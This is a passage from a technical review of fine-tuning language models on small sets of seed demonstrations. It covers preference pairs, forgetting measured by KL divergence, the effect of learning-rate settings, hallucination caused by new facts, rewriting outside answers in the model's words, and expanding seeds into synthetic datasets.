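### Ranking demonstrations above the model's samples

Pairing an answer with a fresh one can work well if the developer wants the model to learn every difference between the two. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs in DITTO, which adapts a model to one person's writing with fewer than ten demonstrations.

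DITTO begins with a short round of SFT on a person's demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and DITTO ranks the person's demonstration above all of them. Seven demonstrations with ten samples each give 70 pairs without further work from the person. After some DPO training, the model writes new samples, which again rank below the demonstrations but above samples from earlier versions of the model. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current sample, 20% compare a demonstration with an older sample, and 10% compare samples from two versions of the model.

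The researchers tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 writers. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on seven texts by each writer, and GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded more like that writer. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods on average, and SFT on the same texts won about 65%. DITTO's win rate on the emails and blog posts fell from 70% to 57% when the researchers generated all the worse answers at the start instead of sampling new ones during training.

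The researchers also asked 16 people to write four emails each as demonstrations. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it. In blind comparisons, participants preferred DITTO's emails 69% of the time and SFT's 56%. These demonstrations were not edits of the starting model's own answers, because GPT-4 wrote the drafts and the researchers trained a different model.

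DITTO's pairs resemble the fresh pairs that made Llama worse in the CLAIR experiment. They probably work here because an author's greetings, sentence length and favourite phrases are what the model should learn. The judges also assessed style and preference, not whether the model could still answer hard questions.

With DITTO, a few seed examples that demonstrate a value can produce a strong training signal, but the method treats the person's text as better than the model's in every respect. If someone writes seven honest but badly organized answers, DITTO will teach the bad organization along with the honesty.

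### Learning from the difference alone

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for why pairs work. They argue that the better answer doesn't have to be good, or related to the model's own writing, as long as it is better than the other answer in some informative way.

Researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an intermediate version of a small Tülu 3 assistant, on pairs of answers from two smaller Qwen models. The model with 3 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers, and the one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected ones. Nobody judged the individual answers, so the larger model's answer was labeled as preferred even when it wasn't better. DPO on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, gave 63.0. In a separate test, DPO on pairs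 from weaker models raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 63.9 to 64.5, but SFT on only the preferred answers lowered it to 56.1.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. If one weak teacher has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction and another has 0.2, subtracting the second from the first leaves a component of +0.1 in the true direction. This can improve a student that is already more accurate than both teachers, provided the teachers' errors do not line up with the student's. Unrelated errors rarely line up in high dimensions, but language models learn from much of the same text and may well share misconceptions.

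This account seems to conflict with the CLAIR result, since the two Qwen answers were written separately. A plausible explanation is that they came from the same family of models and probably had similar habits, so quality would be the main consistent difference between them. In the fresh CLAIR pairs, quality and authorship changed together. Random differences in wording could also average out over the hundreds of thousands of prompts in the Tülu experiment, but a set of 50 seed pairs is too small for that, so shared text should matter more there.

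Quality differences don't always help, either. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model paired with those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made Tülu worse and lowered the probability of both answers. The researchers suspect that this suppressed good behaviour, because even the worse answers were much stronger than Tülu's own. A loss like APO-zero might have helped with such pairs, but they did not test it.

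Their simplest experiment also shows how far a model can overshoot. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three sections beat two raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. The pairs always favored more sections and never showed an answer with too many. Seed pairs that always replace "No" with "Probably" could make a model too cautious in the same way, so the set should also include questions where the confident answer is better.

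## Distance from the model: lost skills, false facts and rewriting as a remedy

If a model forgets more when the training text is further from what it would have written, edited versions of its own answers should do less harm than answers written from scratch. A developer could also make an outside answer safer by having the model rewrite it in its own words. Some evidence supports both ideas, but the size of the training steps seems to matter at least as much as the source of the text.

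### Measuring distance

"Distance" can describe an example or a trained model. For an example, the usual measure is the average log probability that the starting model assigns to its tokens. In the invented 40-token answers compared earlier, this average is −0.30 for the edited version and −1.51 for the from-scratch one, or typical token probabilities of 0.74 and 0.22.

KL divergence measures the distance between a trained model and its starting model, and it depends on everything that happened in training. Suppose the starting model opens its answer to the Lisbon question with "No" 60% of the time, "Probably" 30% and "Nobody" (as in "Nobody can forecast") 10%. The developer would accept either "Probably" or "Nobody". Both trained models in the table avoid "No" 90% of the time.

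| Model | "No" | "Probably" | "Nobody" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Keeps its old balance between the two hedges | 10% | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| Adopts the writer's favourite opening | 10% | 1% | 89% | 1.88 |

The 0.75 is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.675) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.225). The second model moved more than twice as far as the first to learn the lesson equally well.

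Distant examples tend to change a model more, but the amount of change also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the forgetting caused by SFT and by reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. For SFT, stronger models wrote the examples from scratch, with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 writing the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. For reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the model's own answers when they were right, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks.

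Reinforcement learning left scores on old tasks nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only when the model lost old skills, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses on old tasks.

The researchers then looked for the cause in a much smaller system, an image classifier. They first trained it on handwritten digits and items of clothing together, then on the digits alone. In the digit task, any even number counted as a correct label for an even digit, so 0 and 8 were both right for a picture of a 6. Because many labellings were correct, the researchers could compare SFT on labels close to those the network already tended to give with SFT on arbitrary ones.

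In the image network, a curve fitted to the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The same kind of curve accounted for 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image network.

Shenfeld and colleagues calculated labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore preserve old skills if its targets are close enough to the network's original predictions.

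Their mathematical argument explains why reinforcement learning finds near targets without looking for them. Let p be the model's distribution over answers, S the set of right answers and p(S) their total probability. Any distribution q that gives only right answers satisfies

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) − log p(S)

The last term is fixed, so the nearest such q gives the model's own right answers in their original proportions. In the Lisbon example, p(S) is 0.4. A model that always hedges but keeps the original proportions among its hedged answers has a distance of 0.92, and one that always opens with "Nobody" has a distance of 2.30. These figures average over the new model's answers, whereas those in the table average over the starting model's. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and reinforces the right answers, so each step aims at the solution nearest to the current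 model. The proof that training ends at the solution nearest to the starting model needs assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet.

An answer written from scratch is not necessarily the correct one closest to what the model would write. An edited version of the model's own answer is more likely to be close, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test edited examples.

### Forgetting caused by the model's own answers

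This explanation is incomplete. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT on a fixed set of the starting model's own correct answers could be as harmful as SFT on another model's text, although the model's own answers should be the safest data if the explanation were complete.

They used four small Llama and Qwen assistants and three new tasks: IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. After training on one task, they tested each model on the other two, on harder mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. They compared SFT on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B, SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, and GRPO. The table shows their results for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters. Drops are average losses in percentage points on the tasks the model did not train on.

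| Training | Drop after IFEval | KL after IFEval | Drop after MMLU | KL after MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on its own correct answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 |
| SFT on answers from the 70B model | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

Training on the model's own answers lowered IFEval scores far less than training on the larger model's answers, but it lowered MMLU scores slightly more. In both cases, training on text close to the model's own output moved the model far from its starting point, a stronger version of the effect Thinking Machines saw with Qwen3-32B.

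The KL figures also only partly fit the rule from *RL's Razor*. They separate GRPO from SFT very well but don't rank the two kinds of SFT correctly on MMLU. Across the runs on the two smallest models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

Training on fresh samples from the model reduced forgetting. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, then trained it on the correct ones. This version of SFT matched the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used even fresher data and found that a method that amounts to continual SFT on the model's latest correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing GRPO's KL penalty mostly made no difference, except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

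The theory behind this is less settled than the experiments. As Lambert explains, SFT minimizes a KL divergence averaged over the target's text, while reinforcement learning minimizes one averaged over the model's own text. Many researchers would expect SFT to preserve old skills better, because it penalizes a model for leaving any part of the target uncovered. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with bell curves. When the model was a single curve, SFT retained slightly more. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved only the second, while SFT took some probability away from the first. If the new target was very far away, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting. A language model is much more complicated than two bell curves, so the simulation makes the finding plausible but doesn't explain it.

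### How much comes from the settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting in such comparisons comes from training in large steps. They reran parts of Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same data, changing only the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples averaged for each step) for SFT. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the others, in percentage points.

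| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, a loss of 33 points disappears and the model also learns the new task better. The training answers came from another model in both SFT columns, so their origin cannot explain the difference. GRPO still has an advantage in the smaller model, where it causes almost no forgetting.

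For that first row, the original settings were a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 128, and the gentler ones were 0.00001 and batches of 16. With about 12,000 examples and two passes, the gentler run takes about 1,500 steps instead of 190. Its steps are smaller but add up to a larger total, so the harm seems to come from large individual steps rather than the amount of training.

This may also explain why Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about learning rates. They found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but could not match the higher rate on the new task, even after ten passes. Their batches for IFEval and MMLU held 128 examples, so each pass at the lower rate took only a few small steps. The GRPO runs in the rerun also used a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate for SFT on the 8B model. The original SFT setting is somewhat uncertain, because Chen and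 colleagues' paper gives 0.000005 for SFT on that model too. Joshi and colleagues took the higher value from the released training script and reproduced the heavy forgetting with it.

The loss of old skills also depends on how researchers choose training settings, and they often pick those that score best on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues did this for SFT on chemistry questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they gained 2.2 points in chemistry but lost another 7.1 elsewhere, compared with settings chosen for both chemistry and old skills. Testing old skills for every setting takes a lot of compute, but they made the same choices with three benchmarks (MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests) as with their full set of nine.

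The forgetting in *RL's Razor* is harder to attribute to harsh training settings. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best trade-offs across SFT learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and batch sizes from 16 to 128, a range that includes settings close to the gentle ones. They also repeated the chemistry task on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and reaching high accuracy still meant losing a lot of old skill. Joshi and colleagues used the same set of chemistry questions and a model of the same size, but gained 34.6 points on the task and lost only 1.4 points of old skill. They did not rerun *RL's Razor*. Differences in the demonstrations or the tests could explain the gap, but nobody has shown which.

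The two positions may be compatible. Small steps could be a way of learning the new task with less KL divergence. In that case, *RL's Razor* would be right about what predicts forgetting, and Joshi and colleagues would be right that SFT can avoid it. They examined changes in the weights and the loss on the new task as early warnings, but neither worked. Recording the KL divergence in the same runs would be an obvious next experiment.

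Some of the apparent loss of skill may also come from models getting worse at laying out a solution while keeping most of the knowledge they need. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues saw scores drop by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes its own answer, such as code, mathematics and instruction following, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests scored from fixed options.

Researchers comparing edited seed answers with answers written from scratch should therefore choose the training settings separately for each, based on both what the model learns and what it retains. A learning rate that suits edits could do needless damage to a model's existing skills when it trains on complete answers from another author. Gentler settings might reduce the loss of mathematical ability that Qwen3-32B showed after training on GPT-5's answers, which would weaken one argument for editing.

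### New facts and old facts

A writer who knows more than the model will naturally put that knowledge into the answers. Gekhman and colleagues showed in 2024 that as fine-tuning taught models new facts, the models began to give wrong answers about facts they had known before. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and investigated its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

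Researchers asked a small Qwen model simple questions, such as what the capital of a country is, 20 times each, varying the examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts outside the training set.

In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format and got up to 93% of the test facts right. Then it began to memorize the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the test facts fell by about 15 points. A model trained only on known facts showed no such decline, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

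Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might be learning to answer even when it lacks the fact, its memory might be full, or new facts might disturb old ones that it represents in a similar way. To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had plausible names such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model memorized both kinds completely. With a million invented places, its score on real places fell by up to 39 points when the names were plausible and by 0 to 4 points when they were random.

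If the model's memory were simply full, both kinds of name would cause the same loss. The loss also shrank as similarity decreased. With 10,000 places, it was 10.3 points for plausible names, 7.2 when the researchers replaced one of a name's tokens with a random one, 3.8 when they replaced two, and 2.1 for fully random labels.

They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has an internal representation k, called its key, and each possible answer has a direction u. Training on a new subject with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject by approximately

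η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two directions align. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece in proportion to the similarity of the two cities' keys. A lower learning rate makes the push smaller, which fits what Joshi and colleagues found. The account predicts which facts are at more risk but not how much will be lost. Random labels, for example, did very little harm, although their average similarity to real cities in one layer of the model was still 0.45, compared with 0.71 for plausible names.

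Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could originally answer, so their experiment doesn't show that teaching a model to answer beyond its knowledge is harmless. A model might keep all its old facts and still become more likely to invent an answer when it doesn't know one.

The risk in writing seed answers is greatest with details about familiar things. A from-scratch reply about Lisbon might name a local wind or a rainfall record that the model has never learned, and the model represents Lisbon similarly to other real cities. A set of 50 answers contains far fewer new facts than these experiments used. But developers often train on small sets many times, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT's demonstrations, and the damage appears in the later passes, when the model starts to memorize. A writer could test the starting model on each factual claim before including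 it, and leave out those it gets wrong unless the lesson needs them. Editors face the same choice when a correction adds a new fact, though the rest of an edited answer mostly repeats information already in the model.

When training is meant to teach new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend a form of self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, freeze a copy, and then train on everything with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. This reduced forgetting of old facts from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Penalizing changes to the weights did not give comparable protection. When new facts are unwanted, they suggest updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts.

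Both remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, though there was less forgetting to correct. Standard SFT lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from the highest level any run reached, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. Measured from the model's accuracy before training, the drop under standard SFT was only 2.6 points.

### Putting outside answers into the model's words

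A developer can also change the training data instead of restraining the training. *Mind the Gap* describes several ways to do this. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (2024) trains a model on a version of the data that the model itself generated. Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning (2025) uses the model's own answer where it is correct, and otherwise keeps or paraphrases the reference answer. GRAPE (2025) collects answers to each prompt from several language models and, without rewriting them, trains on the one that the starting model considers most probable.

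Choosing answers by probability makes sense only among candidates that are already good. Of the four Lisbon answers, the starting model would probably give the highest probability to its own, which is the overconfident one.

The procedure in *Mind the Gap* improved accuracy in mathematics. It uses the model's own solution where possible, then a retelling, and the expert's text as a last resort. The researchers applied it to about 48,000 problems, with ten attempts at each of the first two stages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% of the problems unaided and another 24% after reading the expert's solution. The remaining 16% kept the expert's text. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. Weighted SFT is the probability-weighted kind that Xie and colleagues also tested.

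| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT on the rewritten set | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| Weighted SFT on expert solutions | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| Weighted SFT on the rewritten set | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Llama got worse at the skill the expert solutions were meant to teach, but it improved when the solutions were rewritten. With weighted SFT, rewriting added only 1.5 points for Llama. Weighting already reduces the influence of improbable tokens, so the two remedies probably overlap.

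Retelling brought the expert's solutions only slightly closer to the model's own writing. When Qwen retold a solution, the average log probability rose from −281 for the expert's version to −259 for the retelling. For the problems Qwen solved unaided, it rose from −184 for the expert's solution to −83 for Qwen's own. These figures appear to be totals for whole answers, so differences in length may account for part of the change. A model retelling an expert's solution evidently keeps much of the expert's reasoning, as it must if it couldn't solve the problem unaided.

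Even so, the retold solutions helped. In weighted SFT on Qwen, replacing only the solved problems raised the average from 36.6 to 38.8, replacing only the retold ones raised it to 38.4, and replacing both raised it to 42.0. All five tests measured mathematics, the subject of the training, so the experiment shows better learning but gives no evidence about forgetting.

In mathematics, unlike for most seed examples, a program can also check whether the retelling reached the right answer. If an overconfident model retells the from-scratch Lisbon answer, it might well drop the tent, shorten the text and restore the "No". Someone would have to check that the caution survived, and for a value that is harder to define than hedging, the check could take as much judgement as writing the answer did.

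### Showing the demonstration to a teacher copy

Another approach leaves the outside answer as it is but never trains the model to reproduce it. In 2026, Shenfeld and other co-authors proposed a method that is also called self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, although it works differently from the 2024 one. The model answers the prompt in its own way. A second copy, the teacher, has the demonstration y* in its prompt and gives its next-token probabilities at each position of the model's answer ŷ. Training moves the model towards those probabilities. In the form that Joshi and colleagues used, the loss is the average over the model's answers of

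Σ_t KL( P_teacher(· | x, y*, ŷ_<t) ‖ P(· | x, ŷ_<t) )

where ŷ_<t is the part of the answer before position t. The teacher's weights slowly follow the model's own. A from-scratch example therefore provides guidance in situations the model actually gets into, which is otherwise a strength of edits. If the model has begun with "No", the teacher can still raise the probability of a qualification in the next sentence.

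Joshi and colleagues compared SDFT with ordinary SFT on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, after choosing the settings of both for learning and retention together.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

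There is little reason to use SDFT on the first two tasks, since its training takes about 1.9 times the resources. SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. The model lost about 19 points on a mathematics test with SFT and about 2 with SDFT, though it lost about 23 points in instruction following with either method. When the average loss was limited to 3 points, SDFT could still gain 18.5 points on the exam and SFT only 7.3. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, but a bad choice could still cause severe forgetting. Staying near the model's own text seems to help most when the new material is hard to learn with small steps.

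### Staying close without learning

A model can keep all its old knowledge and skills by learning nothing new. Kaplan and colleagues' attention-only training protected old facts mainly by preventing the model from learning new ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, preserved Llama 8B's other skills as well as GRPO did, but raised its score on the Countdown puzzle by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO. Both methods trained on the model's own text. SFT on the larger model's answers raised the Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered performance on other skills by 36.4.

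The solution closest to the original model may also be the wrong one. A developer who rewards hedging in answers about the weather might get a model that replaces "No" with "Probably not" but is otherwise as confident as before. Its KL divergence from the original would be small, its old skills would be intact, and on weather questions it would appear to have fixed its overconfidence. To find out whether it had learned anything about uncertainty, the developer would need to test it on other uncertain questions, such as whether a new restaurant will still be open in five years, and on questions where a plain "No" is correct.

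## What survives when seeds are expanded into synthetic datasets

A developer with 50 good examples may want 50,000, and usually has a generator model write the rest. The model being trained then learns mostly from the generator's text and may never be trained on the words of the person who wrote or edited the seeds. That person's way of working can still affect what the model learns, but only through the parts of the seeds that go into the generator's prompts.

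### Self-Instruct, step by step

Many later methods build on Self-Instruct, the procedure that Wang and colleagues used to expand their 175 tasks. Of these, 25 were classification tasks, which ask for a label from a short list, and 150 were not. All 175 start out in a pool, and the procedure then repeats four steps:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and lists them without their answers. GPT-3 continues the list with up to seven new instructions.
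2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, after seeing 31 seed instructions marked yes or no.
3. GPT-3 writes an input if the task needs one, and then the answer. This prompt contains a fixed set of complete seed tasks, with answers. For classification tasks, GPT-3 writes the labels first and then an input to fit each one. Otherwise it tended to favour one label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually made up correct sentences.
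4. A program discards malformed tasks and adds a new instruction to the pool only if it is different enough from every instruction already there.

The last step accepts a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to existing ones is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. For texts of equal length, the score is the fraction of words in that series. "Suggest a polite way to decline a job offer" and "Suggest a polite way to decline a wedding invitation" share seven of nine words in order, so they score 0.78 and the program rejects the second. "How do I turn down a job offer nicely?" scores only 0.33 against the first and passes, although it asks for the same thing. The filter therefore enforces variety in the wording of instructions, but it doesn't compare the style of the answers.

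The procedure produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances, for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the answers were correct. Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least in the right format. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model.

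The seeds could influence the new data in these ways:

| Property of the seeds | Route into the new data |
|---|---|
| Topics, kinds of task, phrasing of instructions | Every prompt for new instructions lists seed instructions |
| Layout, length and tone of answers | The prompts for new answers include a few complete seeds |
| Particular words and facts in answers | GPT-3 would have to copy them from those few seeds |
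| Whether the author edited a draft or started from nothing | None, unless it shows in the finished text |

Many more seeds influenced the dataset through the first route than through the others. GPT-3 wrote at most seven new instructions per prompt, so it needed at least 7,500 prompts, and each seed instruction appeared in more than 250 of them on average. But the published prompt for answering ordinary tasks contains only six complete seeds, and most of the 175 seed answers had no influence on the new answers.

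One of those six is an email turning down a job, with bracketed placeholders for the names. GPT-3 later generated a letter from a pet to its owner with the same kind of placeholders. The seed may not be the cause, since GPT-3's training data surely included such templates from the web, but a generator can easily copy this sort of feature. Proportions are less stable, with classification tasks making up 14% of the seeds and 22% of the generated instructions.

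### Who writes the final answer

Evol-Instruct (2023) uses a model to make existing prompts harder, for example by requiring more reasoning steps or asking about something more specific. The seed's original answer, if it had one, no longer fits, so a model writes a new one. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to about 1.2 million seeds, chosen from 7 million existing instructions for being rare, difficult or dependent on several skills. At that scale, the seeds serve more to determine which topics the dataset covers than as examples to imitate.

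Instruction backtranslation (2023) works in the other direction. A model reads a passage of existing text and writes an instruction that the passage could answer. The passage becomes the answer, so the answer's words are usually a person's. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes how training data for a family of language models was also made from web text, but with answers written by a model. One model might turn a news article into a debate transcript and derive an instruction from it, and a separate answer generator then writes the response.

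Magpie (2024) needs no seeds. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a plausible user message and then answers it. In Du and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B scored 22.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on 300,000 Magpie examples, compared with 7.2 after 100,000 Self-Instruct examples. The datasets differ in too many ways for this to be a test of seeds, but size is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because another dataset with 6.5 million examples reached only 9.1. Magpie can probably do without seeds because the chat model has already been trained on whatever instruction examples its developers used.

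Developers can preserve some of the human text by including it in the synthetic examples. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares two ways of generating professional biographies. In one, the prompt shows the model three human-written biographies and asks for a new one, which may not reuse any of their wording. In the other, the model continues from the opening of a human-written biography, and the finished example keeps that opening, so some of the original text always reaches the training data.

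### Why the difference can disappear

In many pipelines, one model writes a new prompt x′ from some of the seed prompts, and a teacher model then answers it. The probability of getting a particular new example is

P(x′, y′ | seeds) = G(x′ | seed prompts) × T(y′ | x′)

where G is the model that writes prompts and T is the one that writes answers. The seed answers do not appear on the right-hand side. If the Lisbon question is one of the seeds, the new data has the same distribution whether its answer is the edited one, the from-scratch one or missing altogether. The seeds set the topics and the style of the questions, and the wording of the answers comes from the teacher, along with any traits the teacher passes on.

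Changing which model writes the answers can make a large difference even when the seeds stay the same. Wang and colleagues kept their generated instructions and inputs but had a later InstructGPT model write new answers. GPT-3 did 10% better in human evaluation after training on this version. Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had three Qwen models write solutions for *OpenCodeInstruct*, a dataset of 5 million programming exercises. Training on solutions from the model that scored best on three of the test benchmarks gave the best results, by several points.

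Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, made a similar comparison with 1,000 seed questions that already had answers. Small models learned much more from a teacher model's new answers than from the original ones. Kessler and colleagues credit the teacher's better formatting and step-by-step reasoning. The seeds were mathematics and logic problems, so the result does not show that a teacher would improve on carefully written answers about values.

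Seed answers can affect the synthetic data if the generator's prompt includes them, as in Self-Instruct. The second factor then becomes T(y′ | x′, some seed answers). A generator prompted with either version of the Lisbon answer would probably copy its hedging and, to some extent, its length and style.

Expanding edited examples into a synthetic dataset removes the main technical advantage of editing. When a model trains directly on an edited example, the correction stands out because the model already gave most of the other words a high probability. A generator instead takes the whole answer in its prompt as a pattern, and nothing in that answer marks that an editor changed "No" to "Probably". If the generator is a different model, the correction may be no less predictable to it than the rest of the answer.

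A developer could avoid this by expanding the edits instead of the edited answers. The generator's prompt would show each original answer next to its corrected version, and the generator would then correct the starting model's answers to new prompts in the same way. The new examples would consist mostly of the starting model's text, as the seeds did. Chakrabarty and colleagues used their writers' edits as examples for a model in much this way, though they did not train on the results.

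### How many seeds, and which ones

The number of seeds matters, but how much depends on how they are expanded. *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, compared three ways of expanding sets of seed questions: collecting more answers to the same questions, rephrasing the questions, and having a model write new ones. Llama 3.1 70B wrote all the answers, and the researchers trained the much weaker Llama 2 7B on them. The table shows Llama 2 7B's accuracy, in percent, after training on 100,000 examples.

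| Test | Seed questions | More answers | Rephrased questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 100 | 32.1 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| School mathematics | 7,500 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Database queries | 100 | 40.7 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Database queries | 7,000 | 72.3 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| School science | 100 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 73.1 |
| School science | 3,000 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

With 100 seeds and new questions, the model scored within 3 points of its result with the full seed set on database queries but stayed almost 15 points below it in mathematics. Collecting more answers to the same 100 questions eventually reduced accuracy. On database queries, it peaked at 49.3% with 10,000 examples and fell to 40.7% with 100,000, or about 1,000 answers per question.

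Chan and colleagues compared ways of expanding seed data by the number of model requests per seed. They counted a new or rephrased question as two requests, one for the question and one for the answer. Generating more answers to the seed questions worked best when there were few requests per seed. With 100 seeds, writing new questions became the better choice somewhere between 27 and 51 requests per seed. The average switching point was 17.6 requests per seed with 1,000 seeds and 16.4 with the largest sets.

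A developer who turns 50 seeds about honesty into 50,000 examples is far past that point, so most of the effort should probably go into new prompts. Unlike a new mathematics question, which still teaches mathematics, a new question about the future may not call for any hedging, so someone would have to check that the prompts still give the model an occasion to show the intended value. The model used to write the prompts also matters. When Chan and colleagues used the weak Llama 2 7B to write new mathematics questions, accuracy was about 15% lower than with the other models they tried, though rephrasing was hardly affected.

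Ahmad and colleagues compared three sets of programming seed questions by generating 2.5 million examples from each and training two models on the results. HumanEval and MBPP are tests of writing short Python programs.

| Seed questions | Qwen, HumanEval | Qwen, MBPP | Llama, HumanEval | Llama, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small set of LeetCode problems | 81.7 | 83.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| 25,443 competition problems | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.3 | 74.1 |
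| 1.43 million general tasks | 85.4 | 83.3 | 71.7 | 74.0 |

They call the gain from the larger seed sets substantial, which seems too strong. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Qwen's gain from the competition problems amounts to solving about five more, and it gained nothing on MBPP.

Comparing the last two rows also comes close to testing the effect of seed origin. The competition problems came from programming sites, while a Qwen model wrote the general tasks after reading Python functions. After the same expansion, the two sets gave nearly equal results. However, the sets also differed in topic and size. Ahmad and colleagues used only the questions as seeds, so the comparison provides no evidence about edited answers.

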